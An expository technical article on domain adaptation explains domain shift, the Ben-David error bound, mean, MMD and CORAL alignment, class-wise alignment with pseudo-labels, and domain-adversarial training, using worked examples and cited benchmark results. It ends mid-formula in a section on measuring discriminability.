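# Feature Alignment and Domain-Invariant Subspaces in Domain Adaptation

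## Domain shift and the case against aligning whole features

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with models trained on one kind of data and used on another. In a standard example from activity recognition, a developer trains a classifier on phone accelerometer recordings labeled as sitting, standing, walking and so on, then wants to run it on smartwatches. According to *In Shift and In Variance* (Khaked, Oishi and colleagues, 2025), Najadat and colleagues tried this in 2021 with a recurrent neural network and got 45% accuracy, roughly half of what they got in their other tests. People wore the phones at the waist and the watches on the wrist, so the test changed both the device and its place on the body. To separate such effects, Khaked and colleagues had 16 volunteers wear several sensors at once. Recognition got worse as the training and test distributions moved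 apart.

A common remedy is to align the model's features, or representations, which are the vectors of numbers that the network computes from its inputs and passes to its final classifier. Feature alignment trains the network so that these vectors have the same distribution for phones and watches, in the hope that a classifier that works on one will work on the other. Critics object that aligning the whole vector removes or scrambles information the classifier needs, along with the difference between the devices. They would rather split the vector into a part that the domains share and a part specific to each.

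### What can change between domains

The source domain is the labelled data a model learns from, and the target domain is the differently distributed data it must work on. Below, x is an input and y is its label. The usual names for types of domain shift depend on which probabilities differ between domains. *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2023) summarizes these names.

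Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) differs between domains, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y | x), stays the same. Under label shift, which Li and colleagues call "target shift", the class frequencies p(y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Under conditional shift, p(x | y) changes while p(y) stays the same.

Real data rarely show only one of these shifts. *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults* (Khayami, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 13 people aged 61 to 90 who wore smartwatches through a week of ordinary life. Sitting and standing made up 87% of the ten-second windows, and lying and running less than 2% each. A laboratory protocol that asks every volunteer for a few minutes of each activity produces a very different mix, so there is label shift between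 the two settings. The meaning of the labels also differed between age groups. For the older adults, "walking" covered leisure walks (27%), dog walking (15%), shopping (7.5%) and many other activities, whereas for the younger participants it was almost entirely leisure walking (97%).

One network that Khayami and colleagues tested was trained on scripted recordings of students. Its F1 score for walking, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 94% for younger adults in a second dataset and 45% for the older adults. Khayami and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to age, since the two groups also differed in how researchers labelled the data and in whether anyone was supervising.

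Conditional shift can also affect some classes much more than others. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) varies only where on the body the phone is carried, keeping the people, phone and protocol the same. Signals from walking and other locomotion change substantially, while those from static activities stay comparatively stable. A single correction applied to every feature will therefore be wrong for some classes.

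In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, such as phone recordings labelled with activities and watch recordings without labels. In domain generalisation, the learner has no target data at all, "not even unlabeled inputs" (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*).

In their own case, an American online retailer trained a model to predict which customers would stop buying, using people who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 it launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion. For customers who arrived later, the model's AUROC (a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.729 to 0.676. The mix of customers had changed. In addition, large email discounts, one of the most influential inputs, had been associated with customers leaving but were now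 associated with customers staying. This second kind of change, in p(y | x), is the hardest for any method that uses only inputs, because unlabelled data doesn't reveal it.

### The bound behind alignment

The theoretical case for alignment rests on a theorem in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers with two possible outputs. Let h be such a classifier, εₛ(h) its error rate on the source domain and εₜ(h) its error rate on the target domain. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow,

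εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The target error is at most the source error, plus half the divergence between the domains, plus the best joint error. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the domains differ with respect to the family of classifiers in use. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and d is twice the largest gap between those rates over all pairs. The classifier h* has the smallest sum of source error and target error in the family, and that sum is the best joint error λ.

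The proof combines three inequalities. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ d. The source disagreement rate is at most εₛ(h) + εₛ(h*), because h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the three inequalities gives the bound, with the two errors of h* summing to λ.

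The theorem was so useful because one can estimate the divergence without any target labels. To do so, one labels every source example 0 and every target example 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. For a divergence closely related to d, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate of the best such domain classifier. The estimate is 0 if the classifier can only guess and reaches its maximum of 2 if it never errs.

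Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, had already tried an earlier version of the bound on part-of-speech tagging (marking words as nouns, verbs and so on), with financial news as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. On the raw features, the estimated divergence was 1.796, meaning a domain classifier erred about 5% of the time, and the tagger got 25.3% of the target words wrong. A random projection down to 200 dimensions cut the divergence to 0.223, but it also removed most of what distinguishes nouns from verbs, and the tagging error rose to 56.1%. A third representation, built from the way words in both domains co-occur with a few shared "pivot" features, had a divergence of 0.211 and an error of 21.6%. It had a lower error than the random projection at almost the same divergence because a classifier could still fit the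 source labels on it.

The theory led to the advice to make the source error and the divergence small together. Developers can reduce the source error using source labels and the divergence using unlabelled data. Adversarial alignment follows this advice almost literally, training features so that a second network cannot tell which domain they came from. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that a large family of methods amounts to minimising the first two terms of the bound.

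The remaining term, λ, cannot be computed without target labels. The earlier paper assumed it to be small for any reasonable representation, and the later one calls small λ "the most relevant case for domain adaptation". This is reasonable up to a point, because if no classifier does well on both domains, learning from the source would be hopeless anyway. With fixed features, λ is also a constant.

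But a deep network learns its features, so the training that reduces the divergence also changes the space in which λ is measured, and λ can grow while the other two terms fall. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which λ is 0 before alignment and 1 after perfect alignment, when every classifier that is right on the source is wrong on the target. They also ran adversarial alignment on three sets of digit images. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then fell, while source accuracy kept rising. These experiments measured accuracy, not λ, but they show that a developer who tracks only the two terms that can be estimated can miss the point at which adaptation starts to reduce target accuracy.

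### Subspaces and projections

A two-dimensional example is enough to illustrate the alternative to aligning the whole vector. Suppose that, in data from the phone, sitting has the feature vector (1, 0) and walking has (4, 0). The watch adds 3 to the vertical coordinate, so its vectors are (1, 3) and (4, 3).

A linear subspace of the sheet is a straight line through the origin. With more dimensions, it can also be a plane or something larger, as long as it is flat and contains the origin. The orthogonal projection of a point onto the line is the nearest point on it, found by dropping a perpendicular. Projecting the four points onto the horizontal axis puts phone and watch at the same position for each activity, 1 for sitting and 4 for walking. The horizontal axis is therefore a domain-invariant subspace, in the strong sense that the domains agree within each class. The vertical part, which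 the projection removes, is the domain-specific component.

If b is a unit vector along the line, the projection of a feature f onto the line is (b·f)b, and the remainder f − (b·f)b is perpendicular to the line. For a larger subspace, the projection is BBᵀf, where the columns of B are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

The example is an easy case because the device shifts points at right angles to the difference between the activities. If the watch instead shifted every point by (3, 3), sitting on the watch would land at (4, 3), directly above walking on the phone, and the horizontal axis would no longer separate the two activities. Phone and watch would still agree along the line perpendicular to the shift, but the gap between sitting and walking on that line would shrink from 3 to about 2.1. In general, projecting onto the part where the domains agree turns a gap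 of size g into g sin θ, where θ is the angle between the class difference and the domain shift. The projection preserves the whole gap when the two are perpendicular and removes it when they are parallel.

### Four kinds of content

How often the angle is favorable depends on how the domains differ. Li and colleagues sort the hidden factors behind the data by whether they vary with the domain and whether they bear on the label. Their examples come from DomainNet, a collection of pictures of the same objects in different styles.

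| | Bears on the label | Does not bear on the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Varies with the domain** | Digits in pictures of clocks and telephones, whose look depends on the style | The style itself, such as sketch or infographic |
| **Same in every domain** | What makes a bicycle a bicycle, or a teapot a teapot | Background that is alike across styles and classes |

Three of the cells are straightforward. An adaptation method should remove style and keep the identity of the bicycle, and the background does little harm whether it is kept or removed. The digits are harder to handle because they help to tell a clock from a teapot but look different in every style. A method that removes whatever varies with the domain will remove them too.

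Wearable sensors present a problem similar to the digits example. In *WearableBridge*, Zou and Wang (2026) applied a classifier trained on thigh recordings, unchanged, to wrist recordings of 40 people going about their day. Its F1, averaged over four activities, was 35.1%. The angle of the thigh separates sitting from standing very well, but the wrist barely registers it, so thigh recordings contain far more of this useful information about the label than wrist recordings do.

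Li and colleagues assume that these hidden factors produce each picture through a smooth, invertible function, and they prove that a learner can recover the factors under certain conditions. This is a model of how the data arise, and it does not imply that the four kinds of factors lie along four perpendicular sets of directions in a particular network's feature space.

### The criticism

In *From Entanglement to Alignment*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue against aligning whole features. Their opening example is a recogniser trained on data from young adults' phones in a laboratory and then used on elderly people's smartwatches. They argue that the rhythm of walking stays much the same from device to device, while sensor noise and sampling artefacts vary. In their view, existing methods ignore this structure and treat features as "monolithic and indivisible entities", whereas adaptation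 requires "a principled distinction between what ought to transfer and what ought not to". Their method learns a set of perpendicular directions meant to span the shared part.

The case against aligning whole features combines three claims that need different evidence. One is that alignment removes content. Cai and colleagues direct this claim mainly at adversarial methods. They argue that the contest between the two networks is often unrelated to the task, so it removes meaningful patterns along with artefacts. These methods also train on the source labels, which partly answers the objection because it protects whatever the source classifier relies on. It doesn't protect information that would help only in the target domain.

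Another failure is that alignment distorts content. Matching entire distributions, they write, "inadvertently mixes these heterogeneous components", meaning the shared and domain-specific ones. The information may survive but shift within the feature space, so that the source classifier makes mistakes. To tell the two failures apart, one can train a new classifier on the aligned target features with true target labels. The content has only moved if this classifier does well where the source classifier fails, and is gone if both do badly.

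Zou and Wang's results show the same distinction for features that nobody had aligned. Using labelled recordings from a separate group of people, they trained a small map that moves wrist features to where the thigh classifier can use them. On one dataset, selfBACK, this raised the score from 25.7% to 66.7%, slightly above the thigh sensor's 64.4%, so the wrist features already held the information. On their main dataset the map closed only 44% of the gap to the thigh sensor, and wrist recordings may lack the information needed to close the rest. A low score on the target domain is therefore poor evidence that alignment has removed information. Cai and colleagues nonetheless take the uneven results of adversarial methods across benchmarks as a sign that these methods risk discarding valid information.

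The remaining claim, the most ambitious of the three, is that splitting the feature into perpendicular parts and transferring only the shared one avoids both faults. Whether it does depends on what the discarded part contains. Cai and colleagues write each feature as a sum of "domain-invariant semantic patterns" and "domain-specific artifacts". This sum has no term for content like the clock's digits, which vary with the domain but still bear on the label. A method that discards the domain-specific part also discards any such content, which is the fault its proponents find in alignment.

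## What matching means and covariances does to the classes

The simplest alignment methods summarise each domain with a few statistics and train the network until these agree. Most perform marginal alignment, which brings the overall feature distributions together and ignores the labels. Their formulas are short enough to work through by hand, so we can follow each class and see when the criticism of whole-feature alignment holds.

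### Matching means

Suppose a network turns a batch of source images and a batch of target images into feature vectors, with averages mₛ and mₜ. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*, trained a network on the loss

L = L_class + λ ‖mₛ − mₜ‖²

Here L_class is the classification loss on the labelled source images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both batches pass through the same weights. Tzeng and colleagues started from a network already trained on a large image collection, added a narrow layer of 256 units, applied the penalty there and fine-tuned the whole network. They set λ to 0.25. The penalty has no effect if λ is too small, and if λ is too large, all the points end up close together, including those from different classes.

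The test used Office-31, a set of photographs of 31 kinds of office objects from Amazon's website, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. With Amazon as the source and the webcam as the target, the network reached 59.4% accuracy, against 52.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

Two distributions can have the same mean and differ in everything else. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is a way to compare more than the mean. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard definition:

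MMD(P, Q) = the largest value of E_P[f(x)] − E_Q[f(y)] over all functions f of norm at most 1

The functions f come from a family that depends on a kernel k, a formula that scores how similar two points are. If the kernel is the ordinary dot product, the family consists of the linear functions f(x) = w·x with w no longer than 1. The gap is then w·(m_P − m_Q), which is largest when w has length 1 and points along the difference between the means, so the MMD is the distance between the means. With a Gaussian kernel, which falls off smoothly as two points move apart, the family is large enough that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Kernels with this property are called characteristic.

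Nobody has to search through the functions, because the squared MMD equals

E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. In words, it is the average similarity within one domain, plus the average similarity within the other, minus twice the average similarity across them. To estimate it, one averages over pairs in the samples and leaves out the pairs that match a point with itself.

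Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) built MMD into a deep network in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*. The late layers of a network depend more on its training data than the early ones do, so they froze the first three layers, fine-tuned the next two and put an MMD penalty on each of the last three. They used a weighted mix of kernels because each kernel emphasises different aspects of a distribution. Comparing all pairs takes time that grows with the square of the sample size, so they instead divided the examples into groups of two source points, x and x′, and two target points, y and y′. They computed k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(x′, y) for each group and averaged the results.

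### Matching covariances

Second-order alignment makes the feature covariances of the two domains the same. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2016) motivates it with Western films. Most people in Westerns wear hats, so "head" and "hat" features occur together more often than in other footage. A classifier trained on other footage for use on Westerns should therefore learn from data adjusted to have the same correlation.

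CORAL first appeared in Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, and takes four lines of Matlab. It starts from features normalised to zero mean and unit variance in each domain, computes the covariance matrices Cₛ and Cₜ, and adds the identity matrix to each so that both can be inverted. It then multiplies every source feature by Cₛ^(−1/2), which removes the source correlations ("whitening"), and by Cₜ^(1/2), which adds the target correlations ("re-colouring"). Leaving aside the added identity matrix, the new source covariance is Cₜ^(1/2) Cₛ^(−1/2) Cₛ Cₛ^(−1/2) Cₜ^(1/2) = Cₜ, the target covariance. A developer then trains the classifier on the transformed source features with the source labels and applies it directly to the target features.

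Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned the same idea into a loss for training a network:

ℓ = ‖Cₛ − Cₜ‖² / 4d²

The numerator is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices, which Deep CORAL estimates from batches of 128 examples, and d is the number of features. A network could make this loss zero by mapping every input to a single point, so Deep CORAL also trains with the classification loss, and the weight is chosen so that the two losses are about equal at the end of training. Averaged over the six source-target pairs of Office-31, accuracy was 70.1% with no adaptation, 70.4% with the original CORAL, 70.6% with Tzeng and colleagues' mean penalty, 71.3% with Long and colleagues' kernels and 72.1% with Deep CORAL. The differences are small, and the unadapted network already scored 95% or more on the two pairs between the SLR camera and the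 webcam.

CORAL is closely related to MMD with the quadratic kernel (1 + x·y)². The kernel expands to 1 + 2x·y + (x·y)², so the squared MMD is 2‖mₛ − mₜ‖² plus the squared difference between the two domains' matrices of average products of features. If both means are zero, those matrices are the covariances, and minimising the MMD is the same as minimising the CORAL objective.

### One coordinate, two classes

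In a simple example with two classes and a single coordinate s, s is normally distributed around +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, with standard deviation 0.5, in both domains. Half of the source examples are positive, compared with 90% of the target examples. This is pure label shift, because the distribution of s within each class is the same in both domains. The natural source threshold is 0, two standard deviations from each class mean. It misclassifies 2.3% of examples in either domain, so no adaptation is needed.

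The target mean, however, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the source mean is 0, so matching the means moves every target example by −0.8. The positive class now centres on 0.2, only 0.4 standard deviations above the threshold, and 34% of it falls on the wrong side. The negative class moves to −1.8, where fewer of its examples are misclassified, but it makes up only a tenth of the data, so the overall error rises to 31%.

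| Positive share of target | Target mean of s | Error with no adaptation | Error after matching means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.3% | 17.0% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.3% | 31.0% |

A mild imbalance does little harm, but the harm grows quickly as the imbalance increases. Khayami and colleagues recorded older adults who were sitting or standing in 87% of the windows, which puts them near the bottom of the table if the source is a balanced laboratory protocol. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) describes the same problem more generally, noting that when classes are imbalanced, MMD may align the small ones with parts of the larger ones. A richer kernel doesn't help, because a general lower bound for label shift implies that perfectly matching the whole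 distributions would push the error in this example to at least 40%.

The variances differ too. The source variance is 0.25 within the classes plus 1 between them, or 1.25. In the target, the between-class part shrinks to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the variance is 0.61. Matching the source variance means multiplying the target's s by √(1.25/0.61), about 1.43. If the scaling leaves zero where it is, a classifier with its threshold at 0 gives the same answers. But if the task is to predict a quantity such as walking speed directly from s, the scaling makes every prediction 43% too large. This is one reason some regression methods align the angles between subspaces instead.

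This variance gap comes entirely from the class mix. The average of s² is 1.25 in both domains, since squaring removes the sign, and the covariances differ only because they subtract the mean. The original CORAL also does the same damage as matching means, because its first normalisation step centres each domain on zero. In the example, that step alone produces the 31% error. The Deep CORAL loss doesn't compare means, so it avoids that particular fault.

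CORAL can shift the target alone because it transforms only one domain. Deep methods pass both domains through the same weights, so a deep network can move the target alone by −0.8 only if something in the input, such as the lighting of webcam pictures, reveals the domain. Otherwise, the network can lower the penalty only by shrinking s in both domains or by relying on other features. Shrinking s leaves the threshold at 0 correct, and the final classifier can undo it with a larger weight, but replacing s with a feature that predicts the label less well loses information.

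### When matching means is right

Now suppose that the classes are balanced in both domains and that the target device adds 0.8 to every reading. The positive class is then centered at 1.8 and the negative at −0.2, so the source threshold misclassifies 17% of target examples. The target mean is 0.8, so matching the means moves every example by −0.8. This returns both classes to their source positions and the error to 2.3%.

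Mean matching is the correct remedy when the target differs from the source only by an offset and the class mix is unchanged, because it then removes only an artefact. More generally, suppose the classes are at ±1 and the target has an offset δ and a positive share π. The target mean is then δ + (2π − 1). Matching it to a balanced source, whose mean is 0, subtracts both terms when it should subtract only δ.

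Either situation can produce a mean of 0.8, but in this example the variance distinguishes them. It is 1.25 if the device added an offset and 0.61 if the class mix changed. Unlabelled target data can therefore help tell the two cases apart, using information that mean matching ignores, if we assume that the classes have otherwise kept their shape.

### Aligning class by class

One fix is to compare the source and target separately for each class. In its linear form, the class-wise discrepancy is the sum over classes of the squared distance between the class's source and target means. With true labels, it gives the right result in both examples. Under label shift, the class means already agree, so the loss is zero and nothing moves. Under the offset, both classes need the same correction of −0.8.

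But the target has no labels, so the developer has to use pseudo-labels, which are labels the model itself assigns to target examples and then trains on. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Subdomain Adaptation Network for Image Classification*, use soft ones. If the network gives a target picture a probability of 0.7 for "laptop" and 0.3 for "monitor", the picture counts towards both class averages in those proportions. Their local MMD is

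(1/C) Σ_c ‖ Σᵢ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − Σⱼ wⱼ φ(xⱼ) ‖²

where C is the number of classes, i runs over source examples and j over target examples, φ is the feature map that belongs to the kernel, and the weights for class c sum to one in each domain. True labels set the source weights and predicted probabilities set the target weights. Because the weights sum to one, a class that is rare in the target counts as much as a common one. The strength of the penalty rises gradually during training from zero, since early features are noisy.

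The pseudo-labels can be misleading when both kinds of shift occur together. Suppose the target is 90% positive and the device subtracts 0.8, which puts the positive class at 0.2 and the negative class at −1.8. The source threshold labels 41% of the target negative, but three quarters of those examples are positive. They have a mean of −0.69 as a group, and the source's negative class has a mean of −1, so the loss pulls the target examples further down, away from the positive class, where most of them belong.

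A network that can move each group separately would make the pseudo-labels' errors permanent. The outcome is better if the correction has to be one common shift for all the target examples. The best common shift in the first round is only about +0.1, but repeated relabelling and shifting moves the positive class to about 0.83 and reduces the error from 31% to between 4% and 5%. Zhu and colleagues report that their pseudo-labels usually become more accurate as training goes on, as they do in this example when the correction is limited to a common shift.

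### Must the classes spread?

In *Rethink Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) raise an objection that applies to class-wise alignment even when the labels are right. They argue that minimising the discrepancy spreads out each class and pushes different classes into one another, which must reduce discriminability, meaning how well the best classifier trained on the features can separate the classes.

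The argument starts from an identity that is easy to derive. Take one class, with nₛ source examples of mean mₛ and nₜ target examples of mean mₜ, and let m be the mean of all of them together. Define the total scatter V as the sum of squared distances of the examples from m, and the within scatter W as the sum of squared distances of each example from the mean of its own domain. The difference between the two comes from the gaps between the means:

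V − W = nₛ ‖mₛ − m‖² + nₜ ‖mₜ − m‖²

Since m is the weighted average of mₛ and mₜ, it lies on the line between them, at a distance of nₜ/(nₛ + nₜ) of the gap from mₛ and nₛ/(nₛ + nₜ) of the gap from mₜ. Substituting these distances gives

‖mₛ − mₜ‖² = (nₛ + nₜ)/(nₛ nₜ) × (V − W)

and summing over the classes gives the class-wise discrepancy. It is a weighted total scatter minus a weighted within scatter, with the largest weights on the classes that have the fewest examples. Treating a whole domain as one class gives the same formula for marginal mean matching.

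Wang and colleagues interpret the minus sign to mean that the method makes V − W small by making V small and W large. A large W means that each class spreads out in each domain.

The identity alone doesn't imply this. Take 100 source and 100 target examples of the positive class, with standard deviation 0.5 and means 1 and 0.2. Then W is 200 × 0.25 = 50, V is 50 + 50 × 0.64 = 82, and the formula gives 0.02 × 32 = 0.64, the squared gap between the means. One way to close the gap is to keep V at 82 and stretch each domain's cluster until W is also 82, which is the spreading Wang and colleagues describe. Another is to shift the target cluster by 0.8, which leaves the distances inside it unchanged, so W stays at 50 and V falls to 50. The identity holds in both cases.

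Their conclusion needs two further assumptions, which they build into their method. First, a single matrix A projects both domains into a smaller space, so the method can't shift the target alone and can only choose which directions to keep. Second, a constraint fixes the total variance of the projected data. They argue that, with this total fixed, a larger scatter within classes means a smaller distance between classes.

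Even under both assumptions, discriminability may fall but does not have to. The fixed total is the sum of the scatter between classes, the scatter between the two domains' means of the same class, and the scatter within each class and domain. Reducing the second term raises the sum of the other two, but the increase can go to either of them. In the earlier phone and watch example, projecting onto the horizontal axis removes the whole domain gap and keeps the whole difference between sitting and walking.

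The discrepancy's main weakness is that it does not measure how well a direction separates the classes. If we add to that example a third coordinate of pure noise, distributed identically in both domains and both classes, its domain gap is also zero, so it scores as well as the horizontal axis. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, a separate penalty on the size of A then favours directions with large raw variance, whether or not they separate the classes. Discriminability can therefore fall a long way if the data contain uninformative directions that match across domains. Wang and colleagues' plots of projected features show classes overlapping after ordinary class-wise MMD on one task, from Caltech to webcam images.

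*Geometric Understanding of Discriminability and Transferability for Visual Domain Adaptation* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2024) proves that the trade-off between transferability and discriminability isn't strict. It calls a representation maximally transferable if the source and target features of each class span the same subspace, and maximally discriminable if the subspaces of different classes are perpendicular. It combines a loss for each property, and λ is the weight on transferability divided by the weight on discriminability. When 0 < λ ≤ 1 + √2 (about 2.4), minimizing the combined loss maximizes both properties. Above that range, the class subspaces are no longer perpendicular at the minimum, and at λ = 0 some classes may collapse to a point.

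The result counters the claim that alignment must reduce discriminability, but it applies to the optimum under true target labels and a bound on feature size. It doesn't guarantee that a network trained on pseudo-labels reaches that optimum. Luo and colleagues also define alignment and discriminability differently from the mean-matching methods. Sitting at (1, 0) and walking at (4, 0) lie on the same line through the origin, so by their definition the two classes are not discriminable at all, though a threshold separates them perfectly. For the same reason, source and target classes can span the same subspace while their means are far apart.

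### Keeping the classes apart

*Joint Domain Alignment and Discriminative Feature Learning for Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adds a term to the Deep CORAL loss that takes account of the classes, which alignment alone does not. In one version, the term penalises two source examples of the same class if they are further apart than a small margin, and two of different classes if they are closer than a large one. Another version, which needs less computation, pulls each source example towards a running average of its class and pushes the class averages apart. Both use only source labels. The idea is that if the domains are well aligned, making the source classes compact and separate will do the same for the target classes.

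*Contrastive Adaptation Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) uses a discrepancy that models the gap between domains both within a class and between different classes. Wang and colleagues modify their identity directly. One variant multiplies the within scatter by a coefficient β between −1 and 1. Setting β to −1 recovers the ordinary class-wise MMD, 0 drops the term, and positive values reward compact classes. The other variant adds a reward for distance between classes and balances it against the discrepancy.

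| Method | Compared with | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, class averages | Deep CORAL | Office-31 | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, class averages | Deep CORAL | Four digit tasks | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, coefficient β | MMD with a fixed compactness term | Office-10 and Caltech-10 | 53.0% | 55.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, class distance | MMD with a fixed class-distance term | Office-10 and Caltech-10 | 53.8% | 56.2% |
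| Zhu and colleagues, local MMD | Marginal MMD on several layers | ImageCLEF-DA | 83.3% | 90.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues, local MMD | Marginal MMD on several layers | Office-Home | 56.3% | 67.6% |

The discriminative terms add two to three points on average, and more on some hard pairs. For instance, when the target was digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds, Chen and colleagues' accuracy rose from 81.6% to 88.4%. As they increased the weight of the extra term, accuracy first rose and then fell. They chose the weight by accuracy on one of the four digit tasks and used it for the rest. Wang and colleagues searched a grid of values for β and the balance and kept the best, which a developer without target labels can't identify by measuring accuracy. Some of their margin is therefore probably due to tuning. On the other three benchmark settings, their better variant beat the strongest competitor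 by 0.8 to 1.3 points.

Zhu and colleagues' gains are much larger, but label shift can't explain all of them. ImageCLEF-DA has exactly 50 pictures of each of its 12 classes in every domain, so the fault in the worked example doesn't affect marginal mean matching there. Class-wise alignment still beat it by almost seven points. The rest must come from classes that moved by different amounts, from the training on pseudo-labels or from other differences between the two methods.

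An average also hides what happens to single classes. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy by class on VisDA-2017, where the source is computer renderings of objects and the target is photographs. Without adaptation, the network recognised 6% of bicycles and 92% of cars. Marginal MMD raised bicycles to 15% and lowered cars to 87%. Their class-wise method raised bicycles to 67% and lowered cars to 62%, while the average over the 12 classes rose to 75%, from 49% without adaptation. Part of the fall for cars may be a correction, since a network that labels too many vehicles as cars will score well on cars and badly on other vehicles. As with any low target score, the fall doesn't show whether the information that identifies cars is gone or has only moved.

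## How adversarial alignment weakens useful directions

Methods that match means or covariances compare statistics chosen in advance. Adversarial alignment instead trains a second network to find whatever differences it can between the domains, and trains the features to remove them. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard form, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN).

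### One training step

A DANN has three parts. The feature extractor turns an input into a feature vector f. The label classifier predicts the class from f, and the domain discriminator predicts from the same f whether the input came from the source or the target. Training looks for a balance point of

E = L_y − λ L_d

where L_y is the classification loss on the labelled source examples, L_d is the discriminator's loss on examples from both domains, and λ is a weight (not the best joint error, which has the same letter in the theory). The extractor and the label classifier try to lower E. The discriminator tries to raise it, which means lowering its own loss.

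In each step, a batch of source examples and a batch of target examples pass through the extractor. The label classifier adjusts its weights to fit the source labels better, and the discriminator adjusts its own to separate the two batches. The extractor receives gradients from both, with the sign of the discriminator's reversed:

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ)

Here θ stands for the extractor's weights and μ for the learning rate. Without the reversal, the extractor would learn to make the domains easier to separate.

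Standard training software only minimizes a loss. Ganin and Lempitsky worked around this in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) by placing a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. In that version, λ affects only the extractor. The 2015 objective also scales the discriminator's updates by λ, so a small λ slows the discriminator too.

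Developers often raise the weight gradually, as with the class-wise penalty of Zhu and colleagues. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses the schedule (1 − e^(−10p)) / (1 + e^(−10p)), where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through.

The method works well when its assumptions hold. In a toy problem, Ganin and colleagues used two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per class, as the source and rotated the same shape by 35 degrees to make the target. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units misclassified some target points, while the DANN classified every point in both domains correctly.

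### What the discriminator acts on

Suppose the discriminator applies a logistic function to u·f + z, where u is a vector of weights and z a constant. The gradient of its loss with respect to f is then (p − d)u, where p is now the probability it gives to "target", and d is 1 for a target example and 0 for a source example. Gradient reversal moves source features along u towards the target side, and target features towards the source side. The formula does not include the class label, and u has a component along any direction that helps to predict the domain, whether or not that direction also predicts the class.

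This problem is severe in the label-shift example from the last section, where the coordinate s had the same distribution within each class in both domains, but 50% of the source and 90% of the target was positive. The best way to guess the domain from s is to answer "target" when s is above 0 and "source" when it is below, which is right 69% of the time. The same rule separates the two classes. The discriminator therefore acts on the one direction that the label classifier needs, although nothing along it needs correcting.

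When adversarial alignment weakens a direction that helps classify source examples, the label loss opposes the change. For a two-class label classifier with weight vector v, the gradient of this loss with respect to the feature vector f is (q − y)v, where q is the predicted probability of the positive class and y is 1 or 0. The factor q − y has a magnitude of only 0.01 for a source example that the classifier already gets right with 99% confidence. A target example has no label y, so it produces no such gradient. Target features benefit from the source labels only because both domains share the extractor's weights.

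A second example concerns information that is useful only in the target, which training on source labels does not preserve. Both domains have balanced classes at s = ±1 with standard deviation 0.5, and another coordinate b with the same standard deviation. In the source, b centres on 0 for both classes. In the target, it centres on +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. A discriminator can identify the domain from |b| with 78% accuracy, so replacing b with a constant lowers the extractor's adversarial loss without changing the source classification loss.

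The best classifier for the target errs 0.2% of the time before this happens and 2.3% afterwards. The classifier trained on source labels never used b, so its target error is 2.3% throughout. The loss of discriminability therefore doesn't immediately reduce accuracy, but a later step such as training on pseudo-labels can no longer use b. *Towards Category and Domain Alignment* (2021) likewise argues that adversarial training mainly reduces the discriminability of the target data, because the target has no labels.

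### Measuring discriminability

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability vs. Discriminability*, tested whether this happens in real networks by comparing the features of a DANN with those of a network trained without the adversary. Both networks started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on a large photograph collection, and used the office photographs of Office-31 as data.

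One test used the criterion from linear discriminant analysis. For a direction w, it is

J(w) = (wᵀ S_b w) / (wᵀ S_w w)

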